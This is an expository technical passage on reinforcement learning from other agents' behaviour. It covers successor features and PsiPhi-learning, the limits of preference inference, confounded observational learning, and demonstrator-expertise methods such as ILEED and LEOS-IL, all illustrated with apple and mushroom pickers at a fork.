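The learner in the fork example has preferences (1, 0), because it earns 1 for an apple and nothing for a mushroom.

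Successor features extend the list into the future. They are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows agent *k*'s policy:

$$\psi_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\phi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 \phi(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

These totals describe what the policy produces, regardless of who follows it. Multiplying them by the demonstrator's weights gives the action value for the demonstrator, and multiplying them by the learner's weights gives the value *to the learner* of behaving as the demonstrator does. The latter is the same kind of quantity as $V_m$ in Price and Boutilier's method.

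Suppose two demonstrators turn left at the fork. Demonstrator A cares only about mushrooms, with preferences (0, 1), and demonstrator B cares equally about both, with preferences (0.5, 0.5).

| Policy and first turn | Apples | Mushrooms | Value to the demonstrator | Value to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| A, right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| B, left | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
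| B, right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

Both demonstrators are right to turn left, given what they want. A learner that followed the majority would turn left too. With the table, the learner can instead compare the best value available for each turn. Left is worth 0.5 if it continues as B would, and right is worth 0.6 if it continues as A, the mushroom picker, would, so the learner turns right.

The rule behind this choice is generalised policy improvement:

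$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{k}\; \psi_k(s,a) \cdot w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the learner's preference vector. The learner applies the rule again at every step, so it can follow A for a while and then switch to B. If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good for the learner as the best single policy in the set. Barreto and colleagues proved this in 2017, when they introduced successor features in their current form.

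Successor features count everything that follows an action, so they also work for the example of the ladder in the shed. The walk to the shed gets credit for the fruit at the end, as long as the learner goes on to fetch the ladder and climb it. However, the method assumes that the learner and the demonstrators have the same actions available, with the same results. A learner too short to reach the rungs would overvalue the walk, much as it did with implicit imitation.

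### Learning the table from behaviour

Barreto and colleagues assumed that the features were known. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need for predefined features as one of the two main limits of successor features. Filos and colleagues removed this requirement by training neural networks to produce the features, successor features and preferences together from behaviour.

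Training starts with a behavioural-cloning loss, which measures how badly the current estimates predict a demonstrator's actions:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\left(\psi_k(s,a)\cdot w_k\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(\psi_k(s,b)\cdot w_k\right)}\right]$$

This is the soft-optimal assumption again, with the action value written as successor features times preferences. With preferences of (0, 1), demonstrator A's values of 0.9 and 0.3 predict a left turn only 65% of the time. If A turns left on 99% of trips, training can lengthen its preference vector to about (0, 7.7), which predicts that rate. The direction of the vector shows what the agent wants, and Filos and colleagues interpret its length as how greedily the agent pursues it.

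A second loss recovers the features. Ordinary temporal-difference learning knows the feature at each step and learns the totals. Filos and colleagues run the same relation backwards, so they call the method inverse temporal-difference learning:

$$L_{\text{ITD}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| \psi_k(s_t,a_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\psi_k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \right\|$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, and A's expected mushroom total is 0.9 at the fork and 1 in the glade. Then the fork contributes 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 mushrooms. If the total falls from 1 in the glade to 0 afterwards, the glade contributes 1. The same set of features must fit all the demonstrators, although each has its own totals and preferences.

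The learner uses its own experience to tie the features to its goal, adjusting φ and $w_i$ until φ(*s*,*a*) · $w_i$ matches the rewards it has received. It also learns successor features for its own policy through a form of Q-learning and includes them in the maximum alongside those of the demonstrators. For a new goal, it can keep everything else and refit only $w_i$ by least-squares regression.

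The regression is limited by the learner's experience. If the learner has picked apples but never a mushroom, its rewards are consistent with any weight on mushrooms. At the fork, a weight above two-thirds would change its decision from right to left, because A's 0.9 mushrooms would then be worth more than the apples the learner gives up. The learner can find the weight by picking one mushroom, which earns it nothing.

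The features also may not correspond to apples and mushrooms individually, because other combinations of the two can produce the same rewards. Filos and colleagues added a penalty that favours preference vectors with few non-zero entries, which encourages separate features for separate things. In CoinGrid, a small grid with boxes of three colours, the learned features roughly matched the colours. The designer still chooses the number of features. Too few could not represent the agents' goals, but extra features had little effect.

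### What the demonstrations leave open

The learner turned right because it expected 0.6 apples from turning right and then continuing as A does. If A always turns left, very little data supports that estimate.

A's choices constrain only the product $\psi_A \cdot w_A$. Since A gives apples no weight, the cloning loss would be the same if the table had 0.1 or 2.0 in place of 0.6. The inverse temporal-difference loss constrains the apple values, but only for actions that A took. The network has to fill in the missing entry by generalising from other states and other agents, and an error of just over 0.1 in the wrong direction would reverse the learner's choice.

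An underestimate does little harm, since the learner would turn left and get 0.5 instead. An overestimate could do more. If the right-hand path really yielded 0.3 apples and the network's estimate were 0.6, the learner would turn right and get less than estimated, and its own successor features would adjust. But the maximum would still include A's estimate, and the training losses update A's successor features only from A's behaviour. The learner's experience affects them only indirectly, through the features and network layers that all agents share, so in principle the learner could keep turning right for a long time.

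Filos and colleagues reduced this danger by training two successor-feature networks and choosing actions pessimistically based on both. This helps where the networks disagree, but both could make the same mistake where neither has data.

The other limit that *A Reward-Free Viewpoint* lists also remains. Generalised policy improvement recombines policies that the learner already knows about, so it cannot directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new goal. If the best apples grew along a third path that neither demonstrator took, the learner could not find them using the table and would have to explore.

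### How well PsiPhi-learning worked

The main tests used Highway, a driving simulator in which the learner watches the five nearest cars. In one task, the other drivers had different preferences from the learner over speed, lane and following distance. PsiPhi-learning clearly outperformed a DQN that learned alone, methods that only imitated, and a DQN with imitation as an extra training task. When the other drivers had the same goal as the learner, the imitation methods learned fastest, and PsiPhi-learning was slightly slower because it does not assume that the goals match.

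The results were similar in FruitBot, a game in which the learner plays from screen images and must collect fruit while avoiding other objects. None of the three demonstrators had this goal. One collected both kinds of item, one collected the other objects and avoided fruit, and one acted at random. PsiPhi-learning still did better than reinforcement learning alone.

Filos and colleagues also tested the inferred rewards directly by training a new agent on them and scoring it against an agent trained on the true rewards. The new agent reached 92% of the possible score in a simulated roundabout and 77% in CoinGrid, ahead of three imitation methods in both. In FruitBot it reached only 35%, about the same as the imitation methods. The learner in FruitBot therefore benefited from the demonstrators even though the method had probably recovered their goals poorly, possibly because a rough set of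 shared features is enough to speed up learning even if the inferred preferences are wrong.

Practising its own tasks also helped the learner predict what other agents would do. On the roundabout, a network trained only to imitate predicted a little over 80% of other drivers' actions in new data. The full method predicted about 95% after the learner had practised several tasks, because that experience improved the features it used to model the other drivers.

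The learner could change goals quickly by refitting the preference vector. In CoinGrid, it faced new combinations of reward and penalty for red and green boxes. On the two mixed combinations, it scored 0.2 out of 1 before any practice and 1 after one episode. SQIL, an imitation method that also uses reinforcement learning, had not improved after one episode but scored 1 by the hundredth.

### The claim to fall back on ordinary learning

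According to Filos and colleagues, a PsiPhi-learner "gracefully falls back to standard RL" when demonstrations are useless or misleading. The argument is that the learner's own policy is always one of the candidates in the maximum. If all the successor features were exact, adding a bad demonstrator could never make the learner worse off. But they are estimates, and, as in the fork, an overestimate for a demonstrator can exceed an accurate estimate for the learner's own policy.

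The evidence comes mainly from one Highway task, which the paper calls adversarial. The learner had to accelerate and reach a particular lane while every other car stood still. Pure imitation failed badly, and PsiPhi-learning did about as well as a DQN alone. The paper reports this result only as learning curves from three runs.

Stationary cars are easy demonstrators to reject. A learner that has to accelerate would earn very little by standing still, so these cars should rarely supply the maximum. A nearly right demonstrator is more dangerous, as Mirzaei and colleagues found with the agent that always chose the second-best action. A harder test would use skilled drivers heading for the lane next to the learner's, or drivers whose behaviour leads the network to overestimate a manoeuvre they never perform. FruitBot's random agent adds some support, but it appeared alongside two skilled demonstrators.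 No agent in these experiments tried to deceive the learner, and Filos and colleagues leave out strategic settings, where agents must reason about one another's reasoning.

The paper also gives a worst-case guarantee. Let $Q^*$ be the value of the learner's best possible policy, and $Q^\pi$ the value of the policy it gets from generalised policy improvement. Then

$$Q^{*} - Q^{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2\,(d\,\phi_{\max} + \eta)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \eta = \|w_i\|\,\delta_\psi + \left(2 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\delta_r$$

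for every state and action. Here *d* is the distance between the learner's preferences and those of the most similar demonstrator, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list. The term η collects the effects of estimation errors, where $\delta_r$ is the largest error in the rewards and $\delta_\psi$ is the largest error in the successor features.

At the fork, the most similar demonstrator is B, at a distance of about 0.71. With γ at 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ at 1 and no errors, the formula bounds the learner's loss at 14.1. But a learner that can earn at most 1 per step can lose at most 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss below 1, the learner would need a demonstrator within 0.05 of its own preferences, such as one with (0.96, 0.03). Reward errors of 0.01 per step would add another 2.4 to the bound.

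The bound does not support the claim that the learner falls back on ordinary learning, although worst-case bounds are often loose and the learner at the fork does choose well. The bound compares the learner with the best possible policy, not with learning alone, and it gets weaker as the demonstrators' goals become less relevant, which is when the learner would need to fall back. It also assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for its own goal. It does not apply to the Highway experiments, because they used a discount factor of 1, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite.

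### Odd goals or poor skill

A learner that assumes other agents are soft-optimal can mistake a bad habit for a preference. Suppose a novice apple picker would get 0.1 more apples by turning right, but turns left nine times out of ten out of habit. A soft-optimal agent that wants apples would turn left less than half the time, however careless it is. The assumption allows for random slips but not for fixed bad habits, so the learner has to conclude that the novice wants something else on the left.

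A weaker assumption would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, habits and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

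A picker that always turns left could therefore be a skilled agent that likes mushrooms. It could also be one that dislikes mushrooms and reliably picks the worst action by its own standards, or one that wants nothing and simply turns left. All three behave identically in every situation, so more observations would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy perfectly.

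The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. An explanation such as "it wants to do whatever it does" is hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so explaining the behaviour as that of a perverse mushroom hater is about as simple as explaining it as that of a skilled mushroom lover. This result depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

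They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. For example, an observer can infer that a picker that walks past apples probably has another goal only by assuming that it would manage to pick one up if it wanted apples. Such assumptions are often sensible, but a designer should know which ones a method relies on.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed planner and infers the goal. Methods that estimate skill tend to assume a fixed goal instead. For example, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assumes that all demonstrators share one optimal component and differ only in their level of expertise.

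Recent work replaces the usual assumption about the demonstrator's skill with milder ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators and works with a set of feasible reward functions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator that starts out unskilled and improves. They assume either that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time or that its behaviour approaches a soft-optimal policy. In some cases they prove guarantees for methods that infer its reward, and in others they show that no such guarantee is possible.

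This ambiguity is less of a problem for a social learner than for a robot that tries to serve the agent it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with the robot, which could end up working against a person's real wishes. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that if the robot cannot rule out any reward function, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss. The learner at the fork already knows its own reward. It needs to know how many apples lie along a route, which does not depend on why someone else took it. Its rule for choosing actions does not use the demonstrators' preference vectors.

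Even so, the ambiguity can harm the learner in two ways. First, PsiPhi-learning uses the soft-optimal assumption to train the successor features, so a novice's bad habits can distort those features. Second, the learner does need to guess a demonstrator's goal to predict what it will do next month or, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), to judge whether watching it is worth the time.

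### Crowds with mixed preferences

All these methods need records that show which agent did what. A learner that sees only strangers, each making one choice, can fail to learn the truth even if everyone reasons perfectly. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call this failure confounded learning. In their model, agents choose one after another. Each has a private hint about the state of the world and sees what all its predecessors chose, but not what they wanted.

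Suppose that either the apples are on the right and the mushrooms on the left, or the reverse. Of the passing pickers, 70% want apples and 30% want mushrooms. Finding the right path is worth 1 to a picker, except that mushrooms on the right are worth 1.2. The private hints are weak: on its own, a hint can move a picker from even odds to a probability between 40% and 67% that the apples are on the right. Now suppose that the choices so far have brought the public probability to about 36%. The next picker combines this with its hint and turns left with the following probability:

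| Next picker | Apples on the right | Apples on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Wants apples | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Wants mushrooms | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Unknown | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The apples' true location affects both kinds of picker, but in opposite directions, and in this mixture the effects cancel. An observer who cannot tell the two kinds apart expects the same proportion of left and right turns wherever the apples are, so the probability stays at 36% however many pickers go by. If the public probability starts at 50%, it ends up at 36% about 31% of the time when the apples are on the right and about 54% of the time when they are on the left.

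Smith and Sørensen showed that confounding requires at least two types of agent with opposed preferences. With more than two actions and private hints of unlimited strength, it occurs only for exceptional combinations of parameter values. Unlike the agents in the model, a reinforcement learner can also avoid confounding by walking down both paths many times and counting the apples. If it sees the same individuals repeatedly, it can also sort them by what they pick, as multi-intention methods do. A system that removes identities to protect privacy would prevent this sorting.

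Watching other agents' results instead of their choices does not necessarily help. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study agents that all have the same goal and see whether their predecessors succeeded but not what they did, like a farmer who sees a neighbour's harvest but not the planting technique. If each technique suits a different soil, a good harvest could indicate either soil, depending on which technique the neighbour used. Learning generally succeeds when the farmers' private information is poor but can fail when it is good, because well-informed farmers rely on that information and their choices become harder to predict. An observer who also saw the technique would avoid this problem, since in their model the results of either technique eventually reveal the soil.

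## Estimating who is skilled, and in which situations

A designer who assumes that all agents want the same thing can infer from their behaviour who is good at getting it. Under that assumption, if one picker always turns left at a fork and another always turns right, at least one of them is probably making a mistake.

### Scores based on past rewards

Early work on cooperative Q-learning scored agents' expertness by the rewards they had collected. In *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (Ahmadabadi and Asadpour, 2002), three simulated hunters practised separately. At regular intervals, each hunter replaced its table of action values with an average of the group's tables, weighted according to their expertness scores. Sharing made little difference when the hunters had equal experience, but when one had practised six times as much as another, it sped up learning, provided the score suited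 the task.

One of the six scores they tried counted only punishments, on the theory that an agent that has often failed knows what to avoid. This worked well at first. But once the expert hunter stopped failing, the novice's score overtook the expert's, and the expert began learning from the novice.

A single score for each agent also doesn't show where that agent is skilled. In *A Study on Expertise of Agents and Its Effects on Cooperative Q-Learning*, Araabi, Mastoureshgh and Ahmadabadi (2007) worked with agents that had become expert at different tasks. They identified each agent's area of expertise, meaning the part of the environment in which it is competent, either from its movements between states or from scores calculated for each state. Combining the agents' Q-tables by area of expertise worked better than giving each agent one overall weight.

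Both methods require agents to share their action values. Scores based on reward have the same weakness as prestige cues, because they would give a successful mushroom picker a large influence on an apple picker's action values. A learner that can only watch other agents has access to neither their action values nor their rewards, so it has to estimate their skill from their behaviour.

### Errors as random actions

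Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED. It needs records of states and actions, labelled by demonstrator, but no rewards or ratings. It assumes that in state *s*, demonstrator *i* follows the optimal policy π* with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

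$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Suppose a path splits four ways and one branch is best. A demonstrator with expertise 0.9 takes the best branch 92.5% of the time. One with expertise 0.1 takes it 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time, so even the poor demonstrator's records are weak evidence of which branch is best. ILEED adjusts the policy and the expertise levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Demonstrators who agree with the policy being learned get higher expertise estimates, and their records then have more influence on the policy.

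To let expertise vary by state, ILEED learns a list of numbers *f*(*s*) for the skills each state requires and a list $\omega_i$ for how good each demonstrator is at them:

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\left(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\right)$$

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the skills were climbing and navigating, a picker with $\omega_i = (3, -2)$ would have expertise 0.95 at a tall tree that requires only climbing, and 0.12 at a fork that requires only navigating.

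Expertise can still be ambiguous within a single state. A demonstrator who turns left on 80% of trips at a two-way fork has an expertise of 0.6 if the best policy is always to turn left, but is perfect if the best policy also turns left 80% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's behaviour in other states can resolve this ambiguity if those states require the same skills. Their proof assumes that the skills each state requires are known in advance, and that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state.

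ILEED did best where most demonstrators were poor. In a grid world with obstacles where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, while behavioural cloning, which copies all demonstrators equally, scored 0.18. The gain was smaller with human demonstrations of a robot arm placing a nut on a rod. ILEED averaged 66.4% success across seven selections of the data, compared with 61.6% for a strong copying method, and the two tied at 78% when they used all the data. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order from their endgame moves, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

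In all these experiments, each demonstrator had one expertise level for all states, because letting it vary had not improved performance. Expertise varied by state in only one further test, where an agent had to unlock a door, pass a strip of lava and cross an empty room. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one of these tasks. When they acted almost randomly outside their specialities, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When they acted correctly half the time there, ILEED scored 0.86, below the best demonstrator's 0.90. Combining specialists helped here only when they were poor at the other tasks. Beliaev and colleagues had not yet checked whether the state-by-state estimates matched the demonstrators' true skill.

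*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) also treats errors as random, but in continuous actions such as steering. It assumes that each demonstrator intends the optimal action but carries it out with some noise, and that less skilled demonstrators have more noise. VILD infers a reward function and then trains a policy on it through practice. This avoids a weakness of pure copying, in which a small mistake leads the learner to a state no demonstrator visited, where it makes a larger one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VILD scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best method that ignored differences in skill. It ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its noise estimates were less accurate for the worst ones.

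Like the soft-optimal assumption, both models allow for random mistakes but not for fixed bad habits. ILEED's lowest expertise value is 0, which predicts that a picker that habitually turns left will do so only half the time. If enough pickers share the habit, ILEED will estimate that left is correct.

### A good source and a bad source

*Imitating the Imperfect* proposes a method called LEOS-IL that allows consistent mistakes. It treats each demonstrator's records as a mixture of an optimal source and a suboptimal source:

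$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

Here $d_i(s,a)$ is how often the combination of state *s* and action *a* appears in demonstrator *i*'s records, and $d^{*}$ and $d^{\text{sub}}$ are the corresponding frequencies for the optimal and suboptimal sources. The expertise level $\alpha_i$ is the share of demonstrator *i*'s records that come from the optimal source. The suboptimal source can be any policy, including one with a fixed bad habit, but every demonstrator must share it. A group in which some pickers always turn left and others always stop too early would not fit the model.

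The records identify who produced them but not whether they are optimal, so LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the state and action. An action that the classifier attributes mostly to the skilled demonstrators is probably a good one.

The exact relation is

$$P(i \mid s,a) = \frac{\mu_i\left[(\alpha_i-\alpha')\,x + \alpha'(1-\alpha_i)\right]}{\sum_j \mu_j\left[(\alpha_j-\alpha')\,x + \alpha'(1-\alpha_j)\right]}$$

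where *x* is the optimality score, the probability that the record came from the optimal source, and $\mu_i$ is the demonstrator's share of the data. The constant α′ is the share of optimal actions expected where the score will be used, and the method sets it to 0.5.

Suppose two demonstrators with expertise 0.9 and 0.3 supply equal amounts of data. If a record has probability *x* of being optimal, the probability that it came from the better demonstrator is (0.4*x* + 0.05) / (0.2*x* + 0.4). This is 75% for a record that is certainly optimal and 12.5% for one that is certainly suboptimal. In practice, a neural network estimates *x*, the formula turns *x* into a guess about which demonstrator produced the record, and training corrects the network when the guess is wrong. If both demonstrators had the same expertise, *x* would cancel out of the formula, and the records could not be used to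 learn which actions were optimal.

The formula needs the expertise levels, which are also unknown. LEOS-IL therefore starts with random levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the scoring network as if they were correct. It then sets each demonstrator's expertise to the share of its records that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. Because the method learns from its own labels, an early error can reinforce itself until all the estimates are nearly equal. If their variance is below 0.0005, LEOS-IL starts again from new random levels. This check would also reject correct estimates for six demonstrators with true levels spread evenly from 0.07 to 0.13, because their variance is about 0.0004.

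### Why the method has to ask an expert

Suppose that at the fork, the optimal source always turns right and the suboptimal source always turns left. A picker with expertise 0.9 turns right on 90% of trips, and a picker with expertise 0.3 turns right on 30%.

If the sources are swapped, so that left is optimal, and the two expertise levels are 0.1 and 0.7, the first picker still turns right on 90% of trips and the second on 30%.

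| | Right is optimal | Left is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| First picker's expertise | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second picker's expertise | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| First picker turns right | 90% | 90% |
| Second picker turns right | 30% | 30% |

The two explanations give every possible set of records the same probability, so more data cannot show which is correct. Any mixture of two sources has this problem, because swapping the sources and replacing each $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ reverses the ranking of the pickers but leaves the equation unchanged.

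In LEOS-IL, an expert checks the labels on a few records to determine whether the labels are reversed. If most of those labels are wrong, the method flips every label and replaces each expertise level with one minus that level. The main experiments used five checks. On one robot a single check worked about as well, but a single check is riskier when the labels are less accurate. In the hardest test, about 14% of the initial labels were wrong, so checking one random record would lead to the wrong decision about 14% of the time. With a majority of five, the risk falls to about 2%.

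ILEED does not need this query because it assumes that the bad source is random. LEOS-IL can detect a wider range of mistakes, but it needs someone who knows what a good action looks like.

### Practising with an estimated reward

Once LEOS-IL has its scores, the learner practises in the environment, using them in place of the true reward, which it never sees. An action with score *x* gives a reward of −log(1 − *x*), so a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6. Even perfect scores do not guarantee the optimal policy, because the learner may get more reward by repeating a few very high-scoring actions. The paper proves that the learner recovers the optimal policy only under a condition that rules this out.

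The scoring network is initially trained only on the demonstrators' records, so its scores may be wrong in the new states the learner reaches. LEOS-IL therefore keeps training the network during practice. It still trains the network to predict who produced each record, but also to give low scores to the learner's own actions and intermediate scores to blends of those actions and the best demonstrated ones. After each round, LEOS-IL uses the updated scores to reselect the best records.

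Giving the learner's actions low scores makes sense while the learner is a novice. As the learner improves, the network has to score nearly identical actions high when a demonstrator takes them and low when the learner does, and its labels become unreliable. LEOS-IL therefore stops relabelling once the set of best records has almost stopped changing. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling without this cutoff reduced the final reward from 6,085 to 2,130 when expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and from 5,932 to 1,018 when it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15.

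The designer also has to choose what share of the records to count as the best. The experiments set this share to the true average expertise, which a designer would not normally know. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. When the true average was 0.1, a share of 0.05 gave a reward of 5,888 on the Ant task, while a share of 0.2 gave 1,757.

### How well LEOS-IL worked

The experiments used four simulated robots. For each robot, the researchers trained one agent and saved an early version as the suboptimal source and the final version as the optimal one. They mixed records from the two to create six demonstrators with 5,000 records each. The table gives the average reward at the end of training. GAIL, an imitation method, trains a learner until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. The table also includes a version of GAIL that received only the optimal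 records.

| Robot | Expertise | ILEED | Best other baseline | GAIL, optimal records only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 1,526 | 4,336 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,768 | 3,976 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 17 | 116 | 294 | 305 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 34 | 49 | 244 | 195 |
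| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 440 | 1,187 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 605 | 1,140 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

With the wide range of expertise, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as any baseline that used the mixed records, and about as high as GAIL with only the optimal ones. With the low range, where nine in ten records were suboptimal, LEOS-IL still beat those baselines on every robot. However, it did not always come close to the optimal source, which scored 15,948 on HalfCheetah.

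The wide range made skill easy to estimate, with an average error below 0.004. In that test, the best demonstrator supplied 30% of the optimal actions but only 3% of the suboptimal ones. With the low range, these shares were 25% and 16%, so knowing who acted was much less useful for judging whether an action was optimal. LEOS-IL still ranked the six demonstrators correctly but overestimated all their skill levels. On Walker2d, it estimated levels of 0.18 to 0.29 when the true levels were 0.05 to 0.15. Only 43% of the actions it initially labelled optimal were optimal, although refinement during practice raised this to 92%. A learner could use the initial estimates to choose the best demonstrator in the group but not to decide whether that demonstrator was good enough to follow.

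The comparison favoured LEOS-IL in several ways. The researchers built the data from exactly two sources, as LEOS-IL assumes, and the suboptimal source was a half-trained agent rather than the random behaviour that ILEED expects. ILEED also could not practise in the environment, and the researchers left out VILD, which can. On Swimmer, ILEED's best policy during training scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's final 305, but ILEED later lost that policy, and a designer without access to the true reward would not have known which version to keep.

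The model also leaves out partial expertise, even though *Imitating the Imperfect* opens by noting that demonstrators tend to be good in some contexts and poor in others. Suppose one picker is perfect in the east wood and always wrong in the west, and another is the reverse. The two-source model fits their records perfectly if it treats each picker as a separate source. It then has to label all of one picker's actions optimal and all of the other's suboptimal, so half of the labels are wrong. An expert's verdict would depend on which wood the queried records came from. ILEED could represent a similar pair if their mistakes were random.

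### When skilled demonstrators want different things

ILEED, VILD and LEOS-IL all assume a shared goal. *Imitating the Imperfect* does not test demonstrators with different goals, but its equations show what would happen in a simple case.

Suppose three apple pickers and three mushroom pickers are equally skilled and supply equal numbers of records. At the fork, each apple picker turns right on 95% of trips and each mushroom picker turns left on 95%. The two-source model fits these records perfectly with one source that always turns right and another that always turns left. If right is optimal, the apple pickers have expertise 0.95 and the mushroom pickers 0.05. If left is optimal, the numbers are reversed. Either way, the variance in expertise is about 0.2, four hundred times the threshold, so the run would easily pass the check for failed runs.

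The expert's answer now decides which group counts as skilled. An expert who wants apples approves the right turn, and the method rates three excellent mushroom pickers as almost completely incompetent. With an expert who wants mushrooms, the same data would give the opposite ratings. A picker that wandered at random would get 0.5 with either expert, so it would always rank above one of the skilled groups.

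The first rating does no harm to a learner that wants apples and only needs to know which way to turn. It becomes a problem when the learner uses it elsewhere, such as to ignore the mushroom pickers when they cross the river.

The two-source model also handles the river crossing badly. If both groups cross at the same shallow place, the crossing doesn't help identify who made it, so its score is 0.5. The learner gets little reward for an action that every competent picker takes, and LEOS-IL labels it almost arbitrarily. Suppose the method has correctly labelled right turns as optimal but labelled the crossing suboptimal. An expert who checks the crossing will say this label is wrong. If most queries happen to be about crossings, the method will flip every label, and an apple-seeking learner will learn to turn left.

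ILEED uses no expert, so the larger group determines which action it treats as optimal. If apple pickers supply 60% of the records at the fork, the best fit treats going right as optimal and assigns an expertise of 0.9 to the apple pickers and 0 to the mushroom pickers. Because ILEED lets expertise vary by state, it could reach the opposite conclusion where mushroom pickers supply most of the records, and the resulting policy would look for apples in one part of the wood and mushrooms in another. VILD would have similar trouble because it has only one reward function and would have to explain a consistent difference in direction as noise.

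A designer can detect ILEED's mistake by comparing its predictions with the records. With an expertise of 0, ILEED predicts that a mushroom picker turns left half the time, so 95 left turns in 100 trips would show that the picker is not acting at random. This check would not work for LEOS-IL, which predicts the 95% correctly. A good fit also can't show whether the picker has a bad habit or another goal, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

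One possible remedy is to sort the demonstrators by goal, then estimate skill within each group. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning could do the sorting, but it might wrongly classify novices who share a bad habit as a group with its own goal.

Unlike the imitation learners in these experiments, a reinforcement learner receives its own reward, so it can answer the query itself by trying both paths often enough. This would show which group is more useful to the learner at that fork, but not that the other group lacks skill.

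## Choosing whom to watch and when to explore alone

A learner needs hundreds of trips to try both paths at the fork often enough. Watching another picker usually takes less time, but the learner picks no apples while it watches, so watching is worthwhile only if it leads to a better plan.

Suppose the learner wants to cross the river and doesn't know where the ford is. Searching the bank alone would cost it 10 steps on average. A picker that knows the ford is setting out nearby, and the learner could watch it for 6 steps to see where it crosses. If the picker does cross, the learner needs 2 more steps, for a total of 8. If the picker turns off to a mushroom patch on the near side, the learner has lost 6 steps and still has to search for 10, for a total of 16. Let *p* be the probability that the picker will cross. Watching pays if

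$$8p + 16(1-p) < 10$$

which means that *p* must be above 0.75. The picker knows the ford in both cases, so its skill does not settle the matter. An expert that is as likely to stay on the near side as to cross isn't worth 6 steps.

The answer changes if the learner can stop watching early. If the picker's first step shows whether it is going to the river, the bad case takes only 1 + 10 = 11 steps, and watching takes fewer steps on average than exploring alone whenever *p* is above one-third.

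### Copying the majority or the successful

Many accounts of social learning leave out this calculation and describe people and animals as following simple rules, such as copying the majority or copying whoever is successful. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, count at least 26 such strategies that researchers have documented since the 1980s. The rules are easy to apply because they need no theory of what anyone else wants, but this also makes them unreliable when goals differ. The mushroom picker is successful at a different goal from the learner's, so copying the picker goes wrong for the same reason as trusting the colour cue in Ndousse and colleagues' experiments.

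The majority rule can do even more damage. Suppose there are two paths, and five pickers who share the same best path each find it 70% of the time. The majority will be on that path about 84% of the time, so a learner with the same best path does well to follow them. A learner whose best path is the other one will reach it only about 16% of the time by following the majority. With 25 pickers, that figure drops to about 2%, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to be on the path that is best for the group.

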